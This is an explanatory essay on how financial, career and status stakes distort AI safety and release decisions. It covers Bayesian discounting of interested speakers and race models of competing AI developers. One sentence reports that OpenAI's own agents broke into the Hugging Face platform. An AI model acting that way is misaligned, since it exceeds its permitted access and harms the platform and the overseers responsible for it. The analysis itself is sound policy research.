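# How career, status and market incentives affect AI safety and deployment decisions

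## What counts as a distorted decision, and how far to discount an interested speaker

People stand to gain or lose money, rank and influence when someone judges whether an AI system is safe. These career, status and market incentives matter most at the frontier companies, the few firms that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies largely decide for themselves when a model is ready for deployment, either to the public or inside the company.

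Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that over 100 experts helped to guide. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Most of these commitments remain voluntary, and there is no established way to check, before a model is released, whether the company was right to judge a risk acceptable.

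The people who apply the rules usually work for the firm that profits from the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits, calls this a structural conflict of interest and points to pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. A conflict of interest is a stake that could sway a professional judgement, whether or not it does. Outsiders can often see the stake, but it is much harder to establish whether it swayed anyone, and doing so requires a definition of "swayed".

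### The counterfactual test

A stake is what a person or organisation gains or loses, in money, career or reputation, if a given view prevails. A belief or decision is distorted if changing the decider's stake, but not the evidence, would change it. We can test for this by asking whether someone with nothing to gain from either answer would have decided differently given the same test results and documents. The outcome of a release doesn't show whether the decision was distorted, because a disinterested person with the same evidence might have approved a release that ended badly or rejected one that ended well.

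Psychologists have tested whether expert witnesses favour the side that hires them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, describes a study by Murrie and colleagues in which forensic professionals reviewed a case file they believed was genuine and scored the offender on two standard risk scales. Everyone read the same file, and the researchers varied only which side appeared to have hired the expert. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size puts the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts.

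A newer experiment found less of an effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 people trained in judging witness statements a summary of a child abuse case, and told them at random that the defence, the lawyers on the accuser's side or the court had retained them. The groups' overall ratings of the statement's credibility did not differ significantly, but participants on the defence side put significantly more emphasis on evidence that undermined the statement. Half of the participants used a structured method that compares each hypothesis with each piece of evidence in a grid, but the method made no significant difference. The sample was smaller than the planned 206, so the study could have missed a modest shift in the ratings. Still, the result suggests looking at which evidence a decision-maker emphasises as well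 as at the verdict.

The test is unusually clean with language models, because a researcher can rerun the same model and change only its instructions. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), models with a business mandate identified the same risks in the same evidence but judged the situation less dangerous. This happened even when the mandate included a warning that missing a genuine risk would be costly.

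Nobody can observe what a company would have decided about a release if the decision-makers had owned no shares, so outsiders have to estimate it. Understanding how people's financial and career interests influence their decisions helps with that estimate.

### Four routes from a stake to an outcome

Deliberate misstatement is the simplest kind of distortion. Suppose a manager sees a model fail a safety test but tells the board that it passed, because a bonus depends on the launch date. The manager knows the true result, but the board has been misled about it.

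Motivated reasoning is harder to catch because the speaker sincerely reaches the conclusion they would like to be true. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied it at four international debating competitions, where speakers are randomly assigned a side of each motion. The 473 debaters had fifteen minutes to prepare. Just before they spoke, they estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true, with a cash prize for accuracy, and they gave more credence to the facts that suited their side. They also grew more confident that their side had the stronger case. On both measures, the two sides differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the differences remained after an hour of listening to opposing arguments. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. Experienced and successful debaters were less biased about the facts,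 but no less biased in their confidence. An engineer may have spent years on a product, rather than fifteen minutes on an assigned position, but the experiment cannot show whether the effect grows with time.

Through selection effects, a group can come to share a view without anyone changing their mind, because the people who hold it are the ones who join, stay or get a hearing. Neal surveyed 206 American forensic psychologists about their views on the death penalty and whose capital cases they would accept. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the penalty most strongly on average. Another 42 refused all capital work, and they also opposed the penalty more than the 140 who would work for either side. Courts that rely on psychologists willing to take capital cases therefore hear from a group less opposed to the death penalty than the profession as a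 whole.

Hiring at AI companies can work the same way. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the community of people worried about AI risk. People who thought nobody should build such systems had little reason to apply. Some employees who came to think so have left, including the researcher Jacob Coxon, who quit in September 2026 over safety concerns. If the remaining staff broadly agree that the company should carry on, that is partly because some people who disagree never applied or have left.

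The last way a developer can mislead is by withholding information. Developers know which safety problems arose in training and how a model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this never reaches outsiders. There can be good reasons to withhold it, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping a model secure. But a company that publishes four reassuring test results and omits a worrying one has misled its readers, even if everything it published is true.

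### Harms that fall on outsiders

A company can also see the evidence clearly, report it honestly and still do too little about safety, because some of the costs fall on people outside the transaction. Economists call such a cost an externality. For example, when an AI system helps someone make fake sexual images of a real person, the victim bears the harm, and neither the company nor its customer pays for it. Bengio and colleagues observe that incentives to prevent harm are weakest where the damage is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source.

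Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm, of which $5 million would reach the company through lawsuits and lost customers. Society gains $40 million on net from the safeguard, but the company loses $5 million, so a company that counts only its own money will leave it out. This decision is distorted under the counterfactual test, because the same company with the same evidence would choose differently if it had to pay for the whole harm. Better information alone would not help, since the company is not mistaken about anything.

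Developers' own accounts fit the pattern. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents, found that they were motivated to fix risks that threatened the product's success, but less motivated to fix those that added cost or seemed to be someone else's responsibility. The problem can also occur within a firm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers' incentives probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety, so even a loss the owners would eventually suffer may matter little to the current manager.

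Markets may not always underinvest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In this model, competition generally leads the product firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because it does not receive the full benefit of its spending. Theorists have mostly treated competition between providers as a race in which caution slows a provider down.

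### Stakes on every side

Discussions of incentives in AI tend to cover only the companies, where the sums are largest. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which is worth $112 billion at the offer price according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). That leaves them about $28 billion. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so until then their wealth and the value of any planned donations depend on the share price.

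Some AI wealth may go to the people who scrutinise AI companies. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Funding for independent scrutiny would then grow with the value of the companies being scrutinised. So far, though, most of what Coefficient has given away has come from the fortune of a Facebook co-founder and his wife, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

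Critics of AI companies can also have a professional or financial interest in their views. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who told Nolan that Anthropic does not speak for the AI safety community, co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Outside benchmarks are worth more when people distrust the companies' own. Shultz (2026) attacks the philanthropic movement from which many early Anthropic staff came in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, published in a newsletter funded by reader subscriptions. These interests do not show that either man would think differently with another job.

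The table sets out stakes that people in each position could plausibly have. It is no record of who has given way to them.

| Position | Could gain if "safe enough, go ahead" prevails | Could gain if "too risky, slow down" prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Share value, control of a leading firm, a place in history | A name for responsibility; rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet |
| Investors | Higher valuations and earlier returns | Fewer lawsuits; time for other firms they own to catch up |
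| Employees | Shares, bonuses, promotion for shipping a product | Bigger safety teams; the respect of worried colleagues |
| Academics | Company grants, computing power, a later job in industry | Grants for research on risk; press attention |
| Safety charities and their funders | Gifts from people who hold AI shares | Donations and influence that rise with public alarm |
| Sceptics of catastrophic risk | Vindication of past predictions; readers who are tired of doom | An audience for stories of corporate recklessness |
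| Officials | Economic growth, a lead over rival countries | Larger budgets and powers; no blame for an accident |

Almost everyone in this debate has a stake in it, and people in several positions have stakes on both sides. Ignoring everyone with something to gain would leave almost nobody to listen to. But the stakes on the two sides differ in size. A founder's shares can be worth billions, far more than a newsletter could earn from extra subscriptions.

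### Why a motive does not refute an argument

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false purely by where it came from. A close relative, the circumstantial *ad hominem*, is dismissing a position because it serves the person who holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose studies show that their pollution is within the legal limit. The studies may be sound even though they serve the owners.

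Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains how the origin of a belief can still bear on whether it is true. If a belief comes from a reliable process, such as looking at a cat in good light from two metres away, that is a reason to think it true. The reverse inference seldom works. Wishful thinking is unreliable, but like a magic eight-ball, it gives answers that have no connection with the facts, so some of them are right. A belief's origin is a reason to think it false only if the process that produced it is what Klement calls anti-reliable, meaning that it yields false beliefs much more often than true ones. Such processes are rare. The fact that somebody holds a belief out of self-interest is therefore no evidence for or against it.

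Readers should discount an interested speaker's statement only for the parts that nobody else can check. When a company publishes its test method, data and reasoning, a reader can check the steps, and the author's shareholding has no bearing on whether they are sound. If the company says only that the tests went well, the reader has to judge the claim by how reliable the company is. Most statements contain both kinds of claim, and even when the data are published, readers have to trust the company that they are complete.

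### How far to discount

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns this into a sum. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false)

The prior odds describe the belief before the speaker spoke, and the posterior odds describe it afterwards. The discount depends only on the fraction on the right, which is how many times as likely the speaker is to say this when it is true as when it is false. All the probabilities that follow are invented.

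Suppose someone thinks a model is 50% likely to be safe, which is odds of 1, and a company spokesperson then announces that it is safe. If the spokesperson would say so 95% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, the announcement multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and the belief rises only slightly, to about 54%. Taking the announcement as a sign of danger would be Klement's mistake, since that requires a speaker who says "safe" more often when the model is unsafe.

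Now suppose the same statement comes from someone who loses by making it, such as a researcher at a rival firm whose employer would much prefer bad news. This person might say "safe" only 60% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false. The fraction is then 6, and the belief rises to about 86%. The second speaker fails to say "safe" when it is true far more often than the first does, but their saying it is much stronger evidence.

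A company can also make a statement against interest, which is a claim that hurts the speaker. If its spokesperson says "safe" 95% of the time when the model is safe and 80% of the time when it isn't, and otherwise says "unsafe", then "unsafe" comes up 5% of the time when the model is safe and 20% of the time when it isn't. Hearing "unsafe" therefore lowers a listener's belief that the model is safe from 50% to 20%. The same spokesperson's claims deserve a heavy discount when they favor the company and rather little when they go against it.

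Judging whether a statement goes against the speaker's interests takes some care. The day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the charity had signed a public statement against the company. A safety charity that does this may lose future gifts from Anthropic's newly rich staff, but it may also gain attention and donors who dislike Anthropic. Anyone applying the 60-and-10 figures to such a case has to look at both columns of the table first.

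A speaker's silence is also evidence. Suppose a company would publish a certain test result 90% of the time if it were good and 30% of the time if it were bad. It would then stay silent about 10% of good results and 70% of bad ones, so its silence should lower a 50% belief that the result was good to about 13%. If the company instead published only 30% of good results and 20% of bad ones, its silence would barely lower that belief, to 47%. Missing information is therefore strong evidence of a bad result only where disclosure is normal. This is one reason a duty to publish is useful even before anyone reads what is published.

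A similar problem arises when outsiders hear only from people who speak up. Imagine twenty safety researchers at a company, each of whom would warn the public with a probability of 5% if a model were safe and 40% if it were dangerous. An outsider who starts at 50%, picks one researcher at random and hears a warning should raise the probability of danger to about 89%. But newspapers quote whoever speaks up, and the chance that at least one of the twenty warns is 64% when the model is safe and almost 100% when it is dangerous. An outsider who learns only that "a researcher has warned" should therefore raise the probability to just 61% or so. The outsider also needs to know how many of the others looked at the same evidence and were free to talk. If all nineteen did and were, and made up their minds independently, their silence would be much stronger evidence of safety than the one warning is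 of danger. If they kept quiet because they feared for their jobs or their shares, their silence would be very weak evidence.

The calculation also goes wrong when speakers who seem independent are not. Ten independent speakers, each as weak as the company spokesperson, would together raise a belief from 50% to about 85%. If all ten repeat a line written by one press office, they count as one speaker and the belief rises only to 54%. Colleagues who hold the same shares, or researchers who depend on the same funder, fall somewhere in between.

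These probabilities have to be estimated. A speaker's record helps, especially how often they gave the inconvenient answer when it was right. Trying both a generous and a harsh estimate shows whether the conclusion holds under each. The experiments give some reason not to set the fraction at 1 for everyone with a stake. Debaters shifted by a quarter of a standard deviation, and the hired experts in the 2026 study gave much the same ratings whichever side was paying, though they stressed different evidence.

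## Working out how competition changes spending on safety

Researchers can use a mathematical model to compare the decision a company would make with a rival close behind to the one it would make without a rival, a comparison no outsider can make for a real release. The modeller holds the danger fixed, changes what a company gains by winning, and works out how much caution it would then choose. Most of these models start from the concern, also described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor. How much competition reduces caution, and whether it always does, depends on assumptions that vary considerably between models.

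### A race in which precautions slow a team down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a race model that economists working on AI still cite. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions hurts a team's chances just as having less capability does. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

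A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity could come from lost profits, national rivalry or a wish to be first, all of which enter the model in the same way, through e.

The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with corner-cutting. At μ = 1, dropping every precaution moves a team ahead by the full gap between the most and least capable possible teams. At μ = 10, it moves the team ahead by a tenth of that gap.

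Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. All the teams face the same choice, so we look for a safety level that no team wants to change if the others keep to it (a Nash equilibrium). Suppose every team has chosen safety level s, and one team considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it s on average, and losing to an equally careful rival gives it s(1 − e), so a win is worth se more than a loss. The expected gain is εse/μ.
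- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

If the gain is larger, the team cuts further, and if the loss is larger, it adds precautions. It stays put when the two are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

When μ is below en, every team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). When μ is en or more, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

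At μ = 1, two teams with full enmity (e = 1) each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If the teams disliked losing to one another only half as much (e = 0.5), the risk would fall to 60% with five teams and to zero with two. Changing e alone changes how much safety the teams choose, so the lost safety is a distortion under the counterfactual test. Every team in these examples knows exactly how dangerous its AI is, and the distortion arises without wishful thinking or dishonesty.

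Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more, which often raises the risk. If two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 know nothing, the formula gives complete safety and no risk.

If each team now learns its own capability, x, but not its rival's, the equilibrium safety level becomes x/(en − e + 1), which here is x/2. Weak teams cut safety the most, because a team that would rarely win anyway seldom bears the consequences of the extra danger. The more capable team still wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 33%.

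If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. This is worthwhile only if s − Δ is more than the s(1 − e) it gets by losing. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to challenge. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes only 30% of full precautions. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42%.

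That order of risk does not always hold. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 50% when teams know nothing, 78% when they know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's. Adding competitors can also lower the risk in a narrow case. If teams know only their own capability, with e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because the best of five is less likely to be a weak team taking chances.

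### Rivals who can answer each other

Each team in the 2013 model chooses once, whereas frontier companies release one model after another and watch what the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety research, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms care only about profit, which grows at a rate α with a firm's own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

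In a simple case, the danger is a constant rate λ whenever capability is ahead of safety research. Two firms can race at full speed or "pace", advancing no faster than safety research. When both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than when both pace. If λ is smaller than this difference, both firms do better by racing, and permanent pacing cannot last. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because it also falls behind its rival, so racing remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds that larger amount. Between these two values of λ, either racing or pacing can last. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, this range runs from 0.5 to 1.

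A firm's choice then depends heavily on what it expects its rival to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the danger is equivalent to a constant rate of 0.9, which is inside that range. A firm with a small lead considers slowing to the pace of safety research until its rival catches up. If the rival will then slow down as well, both can stay safe permanently. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once. A firm that maximises profit will therefore race, even though the difference is only about 1.5%.

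Greater danger makes these firms more cautious, even though they consider only their own lost profits and not the harm to others. So whether a company could voluntarily slow down depends partly on how large it thinks the risk is, and the company least worried about disaster is the hardest to restrain.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Companies have models in-house before they release them, so suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay L. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. If g = 0.5 and the delay is six months, the lead is three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of danger, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. At low danger openness doesn't help, because both firms would rather race, and at high danger the delay does no harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a related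 result for firms that cannot restart once they stop. Racing until disaster strikes becomes self-enforcing if news of a stop travels too slowly for the rival to reciprocate in time, or if each firm has too little trust that the other is rational.

This differs from the 2013 finding that information is dangerous because the models concern different information. In the 2013 model, a team learns how close its rivals are but cannot respond to what they do, so a narrow lead gives it a reason to take risks. In the 2026 models, a firm learns what its rival has done and can respond, by racing again if the rival speeds up or, where stopping is permanent, by stopping once the rival has stopped. A public ranking of companies' capabilities might therefore intensify a race, while proof that a rival has stopped training a larger model might ease it.

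The 2026 version seems the better guide to present-day companies. Armstrong and colleagues thought their no-information case was close to the AI research of their time, when teams didn't know how hard the problem was. Companies now sell models that competitors can test on the day of release, so they are no longer ignorant of each other's capabilities, though work inside each company mostly remains hidden.

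### Racing when success has negative value

A company might race even if it expected success to do it more harm than good. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts a larger share of them to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

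Dziuda's explanation, published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. In an invented example, the winner earns 10 if there is no catastrophe, the losers earn nothing, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and whoever builds AGI has a 20% chance of causing one. Winning is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. Losing to a rival is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20. If nobody builds AGI, every firm gets 0. A firm that is sure somebody will build AGI therefore races, because −12 is better than −20, even though it would prefer that nobody built it.

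The argument holds only if the firm's entry adds little to the danger. If joining the race raised the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 30%, even winning would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23, and the firm would do better to stay out and accept −20. An executive who says "others will build it anyway" is therefore claiming that the company does little to speed up or worsen the race, and outsiders can examine that claim.

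The same reasoning applies when companies ask for regulation. UChicago Harris reports Bueno de Mesquita's view that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A chief executive can race hard, ask for limits on everyone and be sincere about both. But the company would gain from those limits, so the request isn't a statement against its interest and shouldn't be given extra credibility as one.

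In this model, more money for each firm always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, more money can make firms safer, because they spend some of it on safety. Above that number, more money raises the risk. A large budget is therefore poor evidence of how cautious a firm is without knowing roughly how many firms are competing.

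### Releasing too early, waiting too long and pleasing customers

Besides racing to build a technology, companies must decide when to release it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each release a possibly unsafe AI system now or later. Releasing the system reveals whether it is safe, and a firm can withdraw it if it is not. A firm that waits can run its own tests, but these may be unreliable. Each firm pays for only part of any harm. The paper compares what the two competitors do with what would maximise their combined profit.

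Competition can lead firms to release their systems earlier. The firm that releases first takes a larger share of the market, and this advantage is worth most when both firms' systems turn out to be safe, because only then does it have a successful rival to compete with. Similar technology makes it more likely that both systems are safe, so it strengthens the temptation to go first. In some cases either outcome is stable, because each firm will wait if it expects the other to wait, and release early if it fears the other will go first.

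Competition can also make firms wait too long to release. If two firms' systems are nearly identical and in-house tests are poor, a rival's release provides a free and accurate test of one's own product. Each firm hopes the other will go first, and fewer release than would maximize their joint profit. For a given first-mover advantage, a higher chance that the technology is unsafe changes the problem from premature release to excessive waiting. At still higher risk, competition makes no difference, because neither firm would release immediately even if they coordinated.

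A firm with no rivals can also release a product at the wrong time. Choi and colleagues show that its incentives match society's only when the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to its profit. For example, a firm that would pay for $5 million of a $50 million harm would leave nine times that amount unpaid, so it would time its release correctly only if consumers gained nine times as much as it earned in profit. If they gained less, it would release too early.

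All this assumes that a firm can take an unsafe system off the market before it does further harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are already on thousands of other people's computers. Releasing such a model in order to learn from it is much harder to justify.

Competition can even raise spending on safety, as it does in Tsoy's model of a supply chain, where safety reduces a firm's costs. A travel agency whose chatbot misstates a customer's cancellation rights loses money and reputation, so an agency that trains its chatbot better can sell more and take business from its rivals. Because some of that gain comes at rivals' expense, each agency has a reason to spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit. The company that supplies the underlying language model bears none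 of these losses directly, and it profits from its own safety work only through the access fees it negotiates.

Tsoy's model reaches a different conclusion from the race models because it assumes that safety wins customers, whereas in the 2013 model precautions make a team fall behind. Tsoy considers only everyday failures, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophes. So competition might push a company to spend heavily on making its chatbot polite and accurate but skimp on tests for rare disasters, and its total safety budget would not show this.

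### How large the effects could be

Most of these results show the direction of an effect but not its size. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race between companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Slower work gives safety research more time, but it also lengthens exposure to dangerous systems. A company that arrives earlier has a better chance of a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any company destroys the value of all of them.

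| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

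The common rule here is the single research share that would maximise the companies' combined value. It leaves out what the public would gain or lose.

Gan explains the gap by working out how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a company will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of danger added up over the whole period. Under a common rule, a month is worth waiting if it lowers that total by 0.25 percentage points, which is simply the monthly discount rate, r. For one of N racing companies the threshold is

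Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to win and κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning it. With three companies, Nr is 0.75 points. It is three times the discount rate because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds. The rest is an externality. With κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the contest for the prize adds another 7.5 points. A racing company therefore turns down any delay that buys less than about 8.3 points of safety, 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

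The share of the danger that comes from competition depends on whether competition is removed before or after companies are made to count all the danger they add. If speed first stopped affecting the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If each company first had to count all the danger it added, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing competition would then account for only 39% of the improvement. The two causes multiply each other, so removing either one first accounts for most of the improvement. Competition's share averages 65% over the two orders, but would average 44% if the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%.

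One company's caution reduces risk much less than a rule for everyone. If a single company cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of the one the common rule achieves. UChicago Harris describes the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues more hopefully, saying that rivals should slow down after a company credibly commits to caution. In the baseline of Gan's model, a small act of restraint doesn't change the rivals' speed. It would make them speed up if the prize were smaller relative to what each company keeps anyway.

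Spending more on safety also reduces risk less when companies are racing. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the companies respond by putting 75% into capability research instead of 50%. The risk falls to about 54%, but the same safety share would bring it to 4% under a common rule. A company can truthfully report a fivefold increase in its safety effort while using part of the benefit to go faster.

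These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then chooses the strength of contest that would make them do so. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race, given the assumed danger, but not how strong it really is. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, no strength of contest would reproduce the assumed behaviour. Many changes to the assumptions affect the size of the results more than their direction.

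### A race between paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people play a race, rather than assuming, as theorists do, that they respond in a calculating way. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of ending the game. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and tied players split the prize.

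Unsafe choices carried a risk only for the player who made them. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time faced the maximum risk of losing all earnings from the task, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. The researchers' two main preregistered predictions were that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% group later.

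The rules may be part of the reason. In a nine-round race, one Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. That choice adds a risk of only 10%, even where the maximum risk is 90%, and wins the whole prize instead of half, so a modest amount of cheating on safety is worthwhile in every group.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. The clearest was imitation. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. This resembles the threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can change speed at any moment, where each firm slows only as long as the other does.

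The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This association was statistically significant when the analysis accounted for players' first move (p = 0.048) but not when it didn't (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead was associated with slightly higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. These patterns were found after the planned tests failed, so they need a new experiment to confirm them, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting them as causal.

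The experiment provides only limited evidence about companies. The volunteers had no shareholders, safety team or career in AI at stake, yet many responded to a rival's risk by taking one themselves. So the reaction doesn't require greed for a stock market fortune or an unusually reckless founder. We can't tell from the experiment how strong the reaction is among executives, who have more to lose, more expertise and colleagues who can object. The experiment also leaves out harm to other people, which is central to the debate about AI. And because every participant had a rival, we can't tell how much competition itself added to the unsafe choices.

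Han received funding for this research from the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A finding that races make people reckless would support the case for a pause. But the paper's abstract reports that both planned predictions failed, and this openness about an inconvenient result is a reason to trust the rest of the paper.

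### What experts expect from competition

Equations and experiments with volunteers can't measure the danger from real companies, so some researchers have asked specialists to estimate it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. Participants in such a study give anonymous estimates with their reasons, read one another's, and may revise their own over several rounds. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, looking five years ahead. One was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states rush AI systems out for strategic or economic advantage, making them more likely to release unsafe ones.

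Assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, the experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 on average, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest rating. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from these dynamics at 16.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.0% to 21.6%. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so an expert who expected an expensive software failure could give the same answer as one who expected mass deaths.

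The interval describes the uncertainty in the panel's average opinion, and the true risk could easily lie outside it. The categories also overlap, because a race does most of its damage by making some other failure more likely, such as the release of a model that helps people build weapons. Adding the percentages would therefore count the same disaster twice. The panel is also not wholly independent of the research on races. Han co-wrote the study, many of its authors also served as experts, and specialists who have read the race models may be repeating the models' assumptions.

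The experts also estimated the risks in a world where governments and companies had adopted practical safeguards. Even with these safeguards, they put the chance of competitive dynamics causing a catastrophe between 5% and 10%. They put the chance above 10% for five other risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

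## Telling rivalry for status apart from the pursuit of profit

In the race models, a company that fears a rival's success spends less on safety, whether it is worried about losing money or status. The difference matters when trying to slow a race, because a profit-sharing deal can ease the fear of losing money without easing the fear of coming second.

### Why growth cannot settle a contest for rank

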